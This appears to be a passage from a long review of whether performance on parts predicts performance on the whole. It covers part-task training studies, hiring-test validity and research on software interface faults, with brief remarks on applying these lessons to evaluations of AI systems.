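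In several studies of Space Fortress, part practice did better than whole practice, though the evidence above suggests it should fail for such a task. In *Adaptive and Part-Whole Training in the Acquisition of a Complex Perceptual-Motor Skill* (Mane, Adams and Donchin, 1989), some people practised essential subtasks before playing the full game, while others played a version whose time pressure adjusted to their performance until they could manage the full difficulty. Part training gave better results than every other method. Only one of the two adaptive groups did better than the control group.

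Mane and colleagues suggest that the adaptive groups fell behind because habits learned in the slow game interfered with playing the fast one. This is plausible because the timing of shots matters so much in the game. Wightman's student pilots, who learned on an aircraft with an easier throttle, had similar trouble.

Frederiksen and White also divided the game into concurrent components in 1989 and, according to Goettl and Shute, also found part training more effective than whole training.

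Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues (1989), in *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, compared two methods of part training with ordinary practice of a whole game in 33 people. The hierarchical group spent part of its time on subtasks that built up the elements of an expert strategy. The integrated group always played the whole game, but instructions and feedback directed its attention to one component at a time. The control group simply played the game. The hierarchical group scored highest, followed by the integrated group and the control group.

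The researchers then had people play while doing a series of other tasks. The integrated group's performance dropped least, although it had scored lower than the hierarchical group on the game alone. The integrated group may still have scored lower with the added tasks, but scores on the game alone were a poor guide to how well performance would hold up under them. Fabiani and colleagues conclude that trainers should decide which aspect of performance they want before choosing a method.

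This experiment had only 33 people in three groups, so, like the robot experiment, it could reliably detect only large differences. Part training did better than whole practice in all three studies, so its advantage in this game is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the integrated group coped better with extra tasks, because that finding comes from a single small experiment.

### Why part practice worked in Space Fortress

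These results seem to contradict the average loss from practising concurrent parts separately. One difference is that the part-trained groups in the Space Fortress studies also played the whole game, the hierarchical group during its training and Mane and colleagues' part group afterwards. Bender's separate-practice group never did the two tasks together during training. Learners who have already mastered the parts can use the whole task to practise combining them, as McDermott and colleagues suggest for the robot drivers.

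The choice of parts also matters. Researchers analysed Space Fortress in detail before dividing it, and the subtasks taught strategies as well as movements. Goettl and Shute relate that Wightman and Lintern's 1985 review concluded that splitting concurrent components works better than whole practice only when trainers identify the components systematically. Adams in 1960 and Stammers in 1980 divided concurrent tasks and found no advantage in doing so.

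Goettl and Shute tested one such procedure on their flight simulator. They trained people on the complete flying task, then tested them on its component tasks. If trainees now did better than beginners on a component, it was probably critical to the whole task, because practising the whole task had presumably exercised the skills in that component. In a second experiment, a group that practised only the critical components learned to fly as well as a group that practised the whole task. The procedure therefore showed which exercises a trainer could leave out.

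Some components stop competing for attention once people have practiced them enough separately. In *Automatic Information Processing and High-Performance Skills*, a 1991 study for the US Air Force, Fisk, Rogers and colleagues had people search rapidly changing displays for items from six categories. Some learned all six at once, while others learned them in groups of two or three. Those who learned in groups still formed a single combined set in memory, which had not decayed when the researchers tested people 30 days later. The six categories have to be in mind at the same time, but they all call for the same kind of response, so a learner who knows each category well has little left to coordinate, unlike someone who has learned to steer and shoot separately.

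Researchers disagree about when learners should first meet the whole task. Goettl and Shute describe one view, based on Anderson's work, that learners need to see it early because otherwise they learn procedures that do not fit it. Schneider and Detweiler argued that learners should meet it in the middle of training, once the component skills are stable enough to combine, and Carlson, Khoo and Elliot found support for this in 1990. On either view, learners need to practice the whole task at some point.

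*The Jig-saw of Part-task Training in Dynamic Task Environments* tested part practice on Tetris, in which the player rotates and places falling blocks to fill rows. Seventy-eight young adults trained in three groups. Two practised an important subtask of the game, one with feedback and one without, and the third played the whole game for the highest possible score. The gains suggested that whole practice may work best for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another. Feedback did not seem to help, and how well people played at the start influenced how much they gained. In Tetris, each block a player places changes the choices for the next one, so it is hard to separate a subtask from the game without removing what makes it difficult.

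### Shifting emphasis within the whole task

Learners can also concentrate on one component while doing the whole task. Gopher, Weil and Siegel developed a way to do this for Space Fortress in 1989, and researchers now call it variable-priority training. The player always plays the full game, but the trainer asks for extra effort on one part at a time, such as controlling the ship, dealing with mines or collecting bonuses. Goettl and Shute explain that Gopher and his colleagues thought of a complex skill as a set of responses organised by higher-level strategies, and that learners cannot practise the strategies unless all the responses are present.

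Shifting emphasis also shows learners what happens when they neglect a component. A player told to concentrate on mines learns how long the ship can drift before it leaves the permitted area. Practising each component separately cannot provide this kind of knowledge about when to attend to which component. Someone who always tries to do everything equally well may settle early on one way of dividing attention and never discover a better one.

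In the Army's meta-analysis, variable-priority training had a Hedges' *g* of +0.74 against ordinary whole practice, in addition to its transfer ratio of 1.27. If scores are normally distributed, this puts the average person trained this way above about 77% of those given ordinary whole practice. Both measures agree on a sizeable benefit, unlike the two measures of the overall effect of part practice.

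The advantage of training with changing priorities can depend on whether the test requires people to shift their attention. *Identifying training modalities to improve multitasking in older adults* compared this training with training in which priorities stayed fixed. Changing priorities improved people's ability to coordinate two tasks more than fixed priorities did, as in four earlier studies. Two other studies had found no difference, and the paper suggests that this was because they measured performance mainly when both tasks had equal priority, a condition in which both kinds of training help.

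Later researchers have combined the two approaches. In *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy*, one group of Space Fortress players spent five sessions on a mixture of separate subtasks and shifting emphasis in the full game, then ten sessions on shifting emphasis alone. Every session began and ended with ordinary games in which all the components counted equally, so the researchers could track progress on the whole game throughout training.

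Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994) tested whether playing Space Fortress improved the flying of Israeli Air Force cadets. Two groups trained on the game for ten hours, one focusing on its particular skills and the other on improving their control of attention under heavy load. A matched group did not play. In later test flights, the cadets who had played did much better than those who had not.

This result is striking because laboratory training in combining tasks rarely helps with new ones. Flying may have more in common with the game than most laboratory tasks have with each other, since both require controlling a vehicle continuously while attending to other events. But cadets flew better after either kind of training, so comparing them with cadets who did not play cannot show that learning to control attention was the cause. The cadets who played also had ten more hours of training than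 the others, and some of their advantage might have come from the extra attention they received or the extra motivation that went with it.

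## Whether scores on the parts forecast the whole

Most of the experiments so far, including the one with the flying cadets, compared kinds of practice. An examiner has only a person's scores on the parts and wants to forecast their performance on the whole task. Fewer studies have compared people's scores on the parts with their scores on the whole.

In the version of the component fluency hypothesis that Goettl and Shute take from Carlson and colleagues, a complex skill depends on both fluent components and strategies for organising them. Tests of the components don't measure those strategies, so weak component scores should forecast poor performance on the whole task, but strong scores need not forecast good performance.

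### The same task, alone and in combination

Fleishman (1965), in *The Prediction of Total Task Performance from Prior Practice on Task Components*, had 204 people practise the components of a tracking task singly and in combination. They then practised the total task, which required using several controls to keep the errors on all the displays small at once. Damos and Wickens (1980) described the study's correlations between single-task trials and combinations as low.

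The US Federal Aviation Administration had a practical reason to ask the same question. Instructors at its academy believed that some trainee air traffic controllers had each skill but failed because they couldn't do the parts of the job at the same time. Jennings and Chiles (1976), in *An Investigation of Time-Sharing Ability as a Factor in Complex Performance*, gave 39 men six tasks, separately and in two sets of three. The table shows average performance in each condition. The last column gives the correlation, across the men, between each measure taken alone and the same measure taken in combination. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first predicted the second exactly, and 0 that it didn't help predict it.

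| Measure | Alone | In combination | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, seconds per problem | 10.1 | 10.9 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, per cent correct | 70 | 58 | 0.77 |
| Pattern identification, per cent correct | 90 | 80 | 0.66 |
| Tracking error (arbitrary units) | 4.6 | 7.1 | 0.61 |
| Noticing a red light, seconds | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Noticing a green light go out, seconds | 1.4 | 6.5 | 0.33 |
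| Noticing a shifted meter needle, seconds | 12.5 | 23.2 | 0.17 |

Men who were quick at mental arithmetic on its own were usually quick at it while doing two other tasks. Their speed at spotting a changed light or a shifted needle on its own was a much poorer guide to their speed when they had other tasks to do. Jennings and Chiles suggest that people protect the tasks they consider important, so performance on those still reflects skill at them. The monitoring tasks get whatever attention is left, so performance on them depends on how well each person switches between tasks. An earlier experiment of theirs fits this explanation, since men with a blood alcohol level of about 100 mg per cent got worse at tracking and monitoring but not at mental arithmetic. However, nobody measured the men's priorities directly.

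Noise may also partly explain the low correlations. Meter signals came about once a minute and arithmetic problems every 20 seconds, so a man's meter score probably rested on fewer responses than his arithmetic score. With only 39 people, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.59, and a correlation of 0.83 with one from 0.70 to 0.91. So the gap between arithmetic and the lights is probably real, but the order of the rows in the middle of the table could easily change in a second study.

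The same task done alone was not the best predictor of performance in combination. Speed on the green lights in combination correlated at 0.65 with speed at pattern identification alone, which has little obvious connection with watching lights. It also correlated at 0.61 with speed on the meters in combination, although the two speeds were uncorrelated when the men did each task alone (−0.06). Jennings and Chiles calculated more than two hundred correlations, so some of the larger ones will be due to chance, but an examiner who assumed that the test of a part best predicts that same part would have predicted poorly here.

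Single-task and combined scores can also correlate highly even when the average score changes. On arithmetic, the men kept roughly the same order in combination as alone, but their average accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Someone who knew only the single-task scores could have ranked the men fairly well but would have overestimated the group's average accuracy.

Jennings and Chiles also describe a study by North and Gopher that comes closer to selecting people for a real job. Flight trainees did a tracking task and a digit-reaction task, first separately and then together. Scores from doing the tasks together reliably separated trainees with high potential from those with low potential, but scores on each task alone did not. Doing the two tasks together is still far from flying an aircraft, so a test can be useful without reproducing the whole task if it makes some of the same demands.

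### Similar parts, different wholes

In Jennings and Chiles's experiment the parts competed for attention, whereas the steps of the trajectory task follow one another. In the task, described in *Analysis of a Perceptual Skill* (Salthouse and Prill, 1983), a target crossed the screen from left to right, and the player chose when to fire a projectile straight up to hit it. Salthouse and Prill broke the player's job into five steps: find the vertical line above the launcher, estimate when the target will reach that line, work out where it will cross, estimate how long the projectile needs to get there, and decide whether to fire or wait. They built tests of the first four.

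Their first three experiments used 32 students each and compared the best eight players with the worst eight. The best hit the target on 34 to 38% of trials and the worst on 19 to 21%. The two groups were much closer on the component tests. When the students judged whether a dot lay on the target's path, the good players were right 88% of the time at the easiest level and the poor players 75%, but there was no reliable difference at the harder levels. Judgements about the vertical line showed the same pattern. In one of the timing tests the good players did worse, overestimating the target's arrival time by 236 milliseconds on average, against 57 for the poor players. Goettl and Shute summarise these results as similar component skill in the two groups, which slightly oversimplifies them. The good players had some small advantages, but not enough to predict a hit rate nearly twice as high.

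The groups differed in how they used extra viewing time. The launcher's position varied, so the player could watch the target for less than 0.35 seconds before it passed overhead on some trials and for more than 0.85 seconds on others. The good players' hit rate rose steadily with viewing time, while the poor players' barely changed. Salthouse and Prill infer that good players kept revising their estimates as the target approached, and that poor players estimated once and then waited.

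They checked this by hiding the target after its first 0.22 seconds, so players saw nothing more that they could use to revise. The good players' hit rate fell to 16% and the poor players' to 10%, and the good players stopped benefiting from longer trials. This is the best evidence in the paper, because removing the supposed cause also removed most of the gap. No test of a single step could have shown the difference, since revising means repeating all the steps.

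In a fourth experiment, eight people played about 1,800 more trials, and their hit rate rose from 26.1% to 36.6%. They did no better on the component tests than eight people who had the same starting hit rate but no extra practice, so the tests did not measure what the practice had taught them.

The results are only suggestive, as Salthouse and Prill say. With eight people in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations, so the tests could have missed moderate differences in component skill. They measured accuracy but not speed, and none tested the decision to fire, which Salthouse and Prill think may be the most important step. The good players were also mostly men and the poor players mostly women, and in the third experiment the good players reported playing video games for 133 minutes a week, compared with 7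 for the poor players, so they may have brought other habits with them.

### Finding the parts that matter

Component scores may predict whole-task performance poorly because examiners test the wrong components. Goettl and Shute looked for the right ones on a flight simulator using backward transfer, which means testing people on the parts after they have practised only the whole task.

The whole task was a slalom, in which people flew through as many gates in the sky as they could in three minutes. Goettl and Shute devised 19 component tasks and sorted them into five groups according to how scores on them went together. They calculated backward transfer as the share of the possible improvement that whole-task practice had delivered:

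backward transfer = 100 × (whole-task group's score − beginners' score) ÷ (maximum score − beginners' score)

The scores below are percentages of the maximum.

| Component group | Beginners | After whole-task practice | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying through a single gate | 68.6 | 88.4 | 63% |
| Rolling to a set angle | 41.7 | 61.9 | 35% |
| Finding a gate on the radar map | 35.1 | 40.8 | 9% |
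| Returning to level flight | 83.9 | 83.1 | −5% |
| Changing heading and altitude | 77.3 | 76.1 | −5% |

Seventy-eight people finished this first experiment. Those who practised all 19 component tasks for a day improved on the slalom by 55 to 58% as much as those who practised the whole task. Judging by the table, this may be because they spent much of the day on exercises that people did not get better at by practising the slalom. On the difficult courses, people with low spatial ability made 37% of the gates after part practice and 50% after whole practice, while people with high spatial ability did about equally well either way.

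The row for the radar map shows that a part not worth training may still help forecast performance on the whole task. People with high spatial ability did better both at finding gates on the map and at the slalom, yet slalom practice barely improved map-finding. Goettl and Shute suggest that map-finding may not matter to the slalom, or that it may matter but be a fixed ability that a day's practice doesn't change. A trainer can drop the exercise in either case, but an examiner would need to keep it in the second, because a fixed ability that matters is what an examiner wants to measure. Backward transfer identifies the parts that practice on the whole task improves, which may not be the parts that best predict who will do well.

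In their second experiment, Goettl and Shute tested their selection on 119 people. One group practised the whole task, the slalom, another practised mainly the single-gate tasks, and a third practised the heading, altitude and map tasks. On the easy slalom courses, the single-gate group was more accurate than the heading, altitude and map group. The single-gate group made 58% of the gates in the first block of test flights, compared with 66% for the whole-task group, and 73% in the second block, compared with 67%. By the last block the three groups no longer differed reliably, and they did not differ reliably at any point on the difficult courses.

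Goettl and Shute conclude that practising the critical parts was as effective as practising the whole. The averages reasonably support this, but the statistical evidence is weaker because their planned comparison set the whole-task group against the average of both part groups, not against the single-gate group alone. The study provides stronger evidence that practising the right parts works better than practising the wrong ones.

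In this experiment the most useful part was the one that most resembled the whole. Flying through one gate is a short stretch of the slalom, with the same controls, view and goal. Returning the aircraft to level flight is a more elementary skill, but the beginners already had it.

### Parts that stop mattering

A list of critical components may go out of date as people improve. Goettl and Shute describe Ackerman's 1992 theory of skill acquisition, in which beginners have to keep facts and rules in mind, so their performance depends largely on working memory and general intelligence. With practice, the parts of the task that always work the same way become automatic. Those abilities then matter less, and perceptual speed (quickness at simple visual comparisons) matters more. Kanfer and Ackerman found data consistent with this on a simulated air traffic control task.

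The pattern depends on the component. According to CogSci Summaries, an online collection of article digests, Ackerman expected it for consistent components that require movement. For consistent components that need hardly any movement, he expected correlations with all kinds of abilities to fall with practice, since nearly everyone ends up doing them well.

If this is right, a test that forecasts performance well in the first week of training may forecast it badly in the sixth month, even though neither the test nor the job has changed. Salthouse and Prill found something similar in their game. Players who started out good differed from those who started out poor in how much they revised their estimates. Practice raised hit rates by about ten points, but it changed that pattern only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. So the difference between good and poor beginners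 may not be the same as the difference between practised players and beginners, and an examiner has to know which comparison her test was built on.

### Hiring tests and single candidates

Employers routinely forecast the whole from the parts, and they can later check those forecasts against how the people they hired turned out. In *Signs, Samples, and Criteria*, Wernimont and Campbell (1968) distinguished two kinds of evidence about an applicant. A sign is a score that stands for something else, such as a general ability or a body of knowledge. A sample is behaviour similar to what the job requires. For a typist, a spelling quiz is a sign and typing a dictated letter is a sample. Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers should rely more on samples, on the principle that behaviour best predicts similar behaviour.

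On recent estimates, work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, predict job performance less well than tests of job knowledge do. For years the standard figures for the correlation with job performance were 0.54 for work samples and 0.48 for job knowledge tests. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered them to 0.33 and 0.40, because earlier analysts had applied one correction too freely. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire. If they hire high scorers, those people's scores lie close together and the correlation comes out too low, so analysts adjust it upwards. But many studies had tested people who were already in the job and had not been selected with that test, so their correlations needed little adjustment.

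The lower figure for work samples is not evidence that knowledge tests are better predictors, because the two estimates come from different sets of studies. The studies also usually measure success by supervisors' ratings, which reflect effort, reliability and getting on with colleagues as well as the ability to do the work. A work sample covers only part of the job. An hour of supervised typing, for example, is a small fraction of the roughly two thousand hours worked in a year.

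A correlation of 0.4 is useful to an employer with many vacancies. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, applicants hired from the top tenth on the test would perform, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. An average worker in that group would do better than roughly three quarters of applicants.

The same correlation of 0.4 is a poor guide to how one person will perform. If an applicant scores one standard deviation above average, higher than 84% of the others, the best estimate of their job performance is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, and there is still about a one in three chance that they will perform below average. If an employer picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will do the job better about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. Test scores account for 16% of the variation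 in performance (0.4 squared).

A correlation between test scores and job performance also doesn't show whether anyone can do the job. It can be high even if every applicant fails, as long as the high scorers fail by less. To say that a given score means success, an employer needs to know how people with that score have done on the job.

Those people also have to resemble the applicant. In a group that mixes beginners and experts, almost any test of a component will correlate strongly with the whole task because the experts do better on both, but the same test may be useless among the experts alone. The problem is worse for AI systems, because unless someone has tested comparable systems on both the parts and the whole, there is no reference group for interpreting a system's component scores.

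## Faults that appear when tested software units are joined

When the parts of a program work separately but fail together, engineers can usually trace the failure to particular lines of code, whereas it is hard to find out why a person does well on the parts of a job but badly on the whole. Large software projects record the faults they find, and researchers have used those records to estimate how many lie inside single units and how many in the connections between them.

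### Joining units in stages

*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) describes how AT&T tested a system of more than a million lines of code. Three to five colleagues reviewed each new piece of code, and developers tested it as a unit. As units became available, teams joined and retested them. A capability test checked one portion of the system, and a system test ran the whole system in a laboratory. Testers then ran it under simulated load for long periods, and finally friendly users tried it in live use. These stages overlapped because different teams were changing different parts at the same time.

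Engineers usually join a few units at a time. In bottom-up integration, they start with units that depend on nothing else, then add the units that call those, and so on. If a test fails after they add a unit, the cause probably lies in the new unit or its connections. If they joined everything at once, they would have to search the whole system for the cause.

An invented example shows what these later tests can catch. An online shop lets some customers buy on credit. One programmer writes a function that looks up a customer's credit limit and returns an empty value for the few trusted customers who have no limit. A second programmer writes a function that approves or refuses an order based on its price and the customer's limit. She assumes that an empty limit means the customer isn't allowed to buy on credit, so her function refuses the trusted customers' orders.

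| Test | Input | Correct answer, according to the tester | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up alone | Customer with a £500 limit | 500 | Pass |
| Look-up alone | Customer with no limit | Empty | Pass |
| Approval alone | £80 order, limit of 500 | Approve | Pass |
| Approval alone | £600 order, limit of 500 | Refuse | Pass |
| Approval alone | £80 order, empty limit | Refuse | Pass |
| Both joined | £80 order, customer with a £500 limit | Approve | Pass |
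| Both joined | £80 order, customer with no limit | Approve | Fail |

The second programmer was careful enough to test the empty limit, but she typed in the empty value herself, so her test contained her own idea of what it meant. The first test of the joined functions also passed. To expose the fault, the tester had to choose a customer with no limit.

Either programmer could fix the fault by adopting the other's convention, so it is not obvious which function is wrong. *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices*, by Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner, gives the example of a service that sends a user's identifier as a number to a service that needs it as text. Because a developer could change either service, the researchers had to examine both to check whether such a fault had been fixed.

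The same researchers found a real fault much like the one in the shop. It was in TrainTicket, a railway booking system that other researchers had built for experiments from 41 small programs, or services, that communicate over a network. One service sometimes had no value to send to the service that calculates prices, so it put an empty string into the web address of its request. The price service offered nothing at that address, and the request failed. The developers later made the first service check for the missing value and return an error message.

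### Kinds of interface fault

Perry and Stieg count a fault as an interface fault if it involves something outside a module that the module uses. This definition is broad, and the mistakes it covers fall roughly into four kinds.

Format and unit faults arise when two programmers represent the same thing differently. If one component sends text where another expects a number, this often causes an immediate error. A mismatch of units is harder to notice, because 300 is a plausible distance in either metres or feet. In TrainTicket, one service used the wrong type of web request to contact another, and only the integration tests exposed the fault. A test double that accepts any type of request would hide it.

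Ordering and timing faults arise when events happen in a sequence that one of the programmers did not plan for. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes one in HBase, a database spread over many machines. A server lost its network connection, so the coordinating machine treated it as dead and recovered its data from its log of recent changes. Meanwhile the server came back online, started a new log and went on accepting changes from users. The coordinator had recovered only the old log, so the newer changes were lost when it handed the data to a replacement server.

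Shared-state faults occur when two units depend on the same data and one changes it while the other still uses the old value. Yuan and colleagues found an example in HDFS, which stores files in blocks and keeps copies on several machines. A user uploaded a block, and the coordinator put it on a list of blocks that needed another copy, recording its version as 100. The user then added data to the block, and the machine storing it changed the version to 101, but the list still had 100. When a second machine joined the system, the coordinator requested a copy of version 100. The first machine no longer had that version and rejected the request, so the data remained on a single machine.

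Unstated assumptions are the fourth kind, and the shop's empty credit limit is one. *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes a similar case involving Spark, a widely used program for processing large data sets. A compressed file's size is reported as −1, and the code that reads the file checks that size. Programmers often use −1 to mean "unknown", but a check written for real sizes will treat it as an error. Assumptions about errors also cause faults. *Push-Button Reliability Testing for Cloud-Backed Applications with Rainmaker* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) reports that an application can behave incorrectly if its code mishandles a temporary error in even one call to a cloud service.

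These kinds overlap. The HBase failure depended on timing, but it also depended on the assumption that a server which doesn't answer is dead.

Such assumptions can survive for years between large systems that different organisations maintain. Xu and Sun point out that few of the interfaces between these systems have a formal description. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) tested how Spark exchanges data with Hive, another widely used data system, and found 15 new discrepancies. Both systems were mature, so the discrepancies had survived plenty of testing on each side. The number found depends on how many kinds of data the researchers tried, and it doesn't measure how often users run into the discrepancies.

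*CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) studies failures in which a fault spreads from one component to others in a loop that keeps itself going, even in systems designed to survive the failure of a component. For instance, if a server slows down and its clients repeat their requests, the extra requests slow it further. Repeating a request is sensible for a client, and a test of the client alone would confirm that it works.

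### How common interface faults are

Estimates from the 1980s and early 1990s put interface faults at about two-fifths to two-thirds of all faults. Perry and Stieg cite Basili and Perricone's study of a medium-sized system, in which interface faults were the largest class, at 39% of the total. Perry and Evangelist reported 68% for a large real-time system, which has to respond to events within strict time limits.

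Perry and Stieg then studied one release of the AT&T system, in which about 15 to 20% of the code was new. They sent questionnaires to the developers who had dealt with the faults, and about two-thirds replied. For design and coding faults, each developer chose the closest of 22 fault types. Perry and Stieg classed six of these types as implementation faults, which lie inside a module, and the rest as interface faults, which made up 49% of the total. Perry and Evangelist's 68% covered all the faults in their data, not only design and coding faults, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

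The 49% also depends on which types of fault are counted as interface faults. The interface group includes error handling, resource allocation and mistakes with data structures, which made up about 8% of all faults and often lie inside one module. Moving them out would lower the interface share to 41%. The implementation group includes code that was too complicated to understand, which made up another 8%, and Perry and Stieg acknowledge that some of those faults may involve interfaces. Counting all of them as interface faults would raise the share to 57%. All of these figures are consistent with saying that roughly half the recorded faults concerned connections between modules.

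The table shows some of the most common types, along with race conditions, in which two parts of a program use the same data without proper coordination.

| Fault type | Classed as | Share of faults (%) | Developers could reproduce at will (%) | Took six days or more to fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate function inside a module | Implementation | 25 | 74 | 14 |
| Badly structured or incomprehensible interface | Interface | 11 | 66 | 27 |
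| Unexpected dependency on another part | Interface | 8 | 78 | 38 |
| Low-level logic | Implementation | 8 | 73 | 4 |
| Badly structured or incomprehensible code | Implementation | 8 | 55 | 39 |
| Race condition | Interface | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| All design and coding faults | | 100 | 68 | 22 |

Interface faults were on average no harder to find than implementation faults, but they took longer to fix. When Perry and Stieg weighted each fault by repair time, the interface share rose from 49% to 56%. Race conditions were harder to find because developers could reproduce only one in eight of them at will, so someone can run the joined system many times without seeing one.

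If interface faults come from things that nobody wrote down, they should be most common where documents had gaps. The evidence for this is mixed. Developers blamed missing requirements for only 5% of all faults, but 80% of those were interface faults. They blamed missing design information for nearly five times as many faults, which split almost evenly between interface and implementation.

### What the fault records leave out

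Perry and Stieg counted only faults that people logged once testing of larger portions of the system had begun. By then, reviews and unit tests had removed many mistakes that nobody recorded, which raises the interface share of the recorded faults. In a hypothetical project, programmers make 900 mistakes inside units and 100 in the connections between them, and unit testing removes 90% of the first group and none of the second. The records would then contain 90 implementation faults and 100 interface faults, so interface faults would be 53% of the recorded total but only 10% of the mistakes.

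The recorded share is therefore a poor measure of how often programmers get interfaces wrong. It is more useful for judging what could still go wrong after unit tests pass, because it describes the faults that remain at that point. In the AT&T system, about half of those faults were inside single modules. The theory of test adequacy explains why unit tests can miss faults in the unit itself.

Eldh, Punnekkat and colleagues (2007), in *Component Testing Is Not Enough*, studied faults in Ericsson's telecommunications middleware, the software that connects applications to the underlying system. Between 2003 and 2006 the company recorded 4,769 failure reports for the system. The researchers took 362 whose corrections they could trace to the code using labels. After they removed duplicates and failures with causes outside the code, such as problems with the build process, 170 failures remained,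 which they traced to 204 faults in the code.

The largest class, with 78 faults, was missing code, such as a case the developer had not handled. Another 17 faults involved superfluous code. Eldh and colleagues conclude that most faults belong to these two classes and first appear at integration or system level. The two classes account for 53% of the 170 failures but 47% of the 204 faults, so "most" is correct only when counting failures.

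The claim that these faults first appear at integration or system level is also an inference, since nobody reran the component tests to see which faults they could catch. The inference is reasonable for missing code, because a developer who doesn't know that a case can arise will neither write code for it nor test it. The researchers also argue that component tests could not have found the faults that required changes to more than one file, which were about a third of the total. This argument is weaker, because several files can belong to the same component and a test can run all of them together.

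The Ericsson study also gives some evidence for component testing. In 2005 the company improved its component tests, and according to Eldh and colleagues this greatly improved quality. Before then most failure reports came from customers and teams building applications, and afterwards most came from within the organisation that wrote the software. Over the same period the company went from one level of testing to more than four, so component tests may explain only part of the improvement.

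### Component and integration tests on the same system

The TrainTicket study avoids some of these problems because Gregor and colleagues had people test the same system at two levels. Over three months, fifteen computer science students in four teams first tested each service alone, using test doubles for the other services. Then they joined the services from the bottom up and tested the connections. The researchers merged the teams' work into 1,365 component tests and 210 integration tests, which together exposed 51 faults.

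| Found by | Faults | Share of the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests only | 36 | 71% |
| Integration tests only | 10 | 20% |
| Both | 5 | 10% |

In this system, component tests alone would have found four out of five faults. Integration tests found about 7 faults per 100 tests, compared with 3 for component tests. This comparison is rough because the number of tests depends on how finely the testers divided their scenarios, and several tests can expose the same fault.

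Six of the ten faults that only integration tests found involved empty or missing values. In three, a service put an empty string into a request; in two, it failed to check whether a reply was empty; and in one, it checked wrongly for a missing list. This fits the shop example. But component tests alone found ten other faults in handling missing values, so a test of one service can catch such mistakes if the tester thinks to try a missing value.

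Tests at one level can expose faults that lie at another. One service added two numbers and ignored the sum, a mistake inside a single unit, but only integration tests exposed it. Perhaps the test doubles in the component tests never supplied data for which the sum mattered. Conversely, component tests exposed several faults in access rules that affect how services connect.

TrainTicket probably gives too low an estimate of the share of faults that lie in the connections between services. It had no written specification, so the students worked out from the code what each service should do. If two services followed conflicting conventions, the students may have accepted both as intended. For example, the cancellation service cancels a ticket whether or not the payment service has issued the refund, and without a specification Gregor and colleagues could not tell whether the developers intended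 this. The system also has no real users, and its faults may differ from those in commercial software.

### Evidence that small tests could catch most failures

Two other bodies of evidence suggest that testing can be simpler than these studies imply. The first is about how many input values must occur together to make software fail. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn compares six studies of medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. No failure in these studies required more than four to six particular input values to occur together.

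If this holds generally, testers can save a great deal of work. A program with ten settings, each with three possible values, can be set up in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. But any four settings have only 3⁴, or 81, combinations, and each test covers one combination for every group of four. Covering every combination of any four settings therefore takes at least 81 tests, and somewhat more in practice. For any six settings, the minimum is 729.

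Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". The collision-avoidance study used errors that researchers had planted, and a failure that needs ten values to coincide might be so rare that nobody has reported it. The finding is also about input values, not components. The shop's credit fault needs only one unusual value, the empty limit, but it appears only when testers join the two functions. A low number of interacting values can therefore help testers choose inputs for the joined system, but it doesn't justify testing the components only separately.

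Yuan and colleagues examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines, including HBase and HDFS. They judged that a unit test could reproduce 153 of them (77%). This looks hard to reconcile with the claim that joined systems fail in ways that unit tests miss, especially as these systems consist mostly of interactions between machines.

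Part of the answer is that the researchers use "unit test" broadly. Their example test for the HBase failure starts a miniature cluster of three communicating processes, simulates the lost connection, writes data and then checks whether any is missing. This is an integration test under the ISTQB definitions. The figure also varies with the tools available. It was 58% for the database Redis, whose unit-test framework accepts only command-line commands and cannot simulate a machine failure. The researchers reproduced only 73 of the 198 failures themselves, so for at least 80 of the 153 they relied on reading the reports and the code.

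The failures were nevertheless simpler than one might expect. Almost all of them (98%) could occur on three or fewer machines, although the systems often run on hundreds or thousands. Ninety per cent needed at most three events, such as writing a file or restarting a machine. A developer could therefore reproduce most of them without access to the user's cluster or data.

### Before and after the failure

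A test that reproduces a failure is much easier to write once the failure has happened. Yuan and colleagues looked for a test after reading a report, a diagnosis and usually a correction. The original developers had none of these when they chose their tests. The researchers note that the systems had undergone thorough unit testing and were in constant use at many organisations.

Diligent developers missed these failures because there are so many possible tests. Yuan and colleagues sorted the triggering events into nine broad categories, so three events in a row can occur in 9³, or 729, sequences of categories. The order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several events. The details of each event can matter too. In the HDFS failure, the user had to add to the same block that was waiting for a copy, before the second machine started. All three steps are routine, and developers had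 surely tested each of them many times.

So unit tests could have caught most of these failures, but the developers had to choose their tests without knowing what would go wrong, and the tests they chose missed the failures. Evaluators who want to predict how a whole system will behave from tests of its parts, including people who write component evaluations of AI systems, have the same problem. They have to guess in advance what each part will receive from the others.

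Choosing the right inputs is not enough to find a fault caused by an unstated assumption. In the shop example, the second programmer had already tested her function with an empty limit. A unit test written after the failure would use the same input and change only the expected answer, from "refuse" to "approve". More tests of her own function would not have revealed the mistake, because she would have checked each result against the same wrong idea. She needed information from outside the unit, which she could have got by joining the functions or asking the other programmer.

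Hindsight does not explain all of Yuan and colleagues' results, though. Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning they stopped all or most users from using the system normally. In 92% of these, the system had detected a manageable error and then handled it badly. In one HBase failure, the file system briefly returned an error while the database was splitting a table in two. The error-handling code only logged the error, and the data was lost because the old table was gone and the new ones did not exist.

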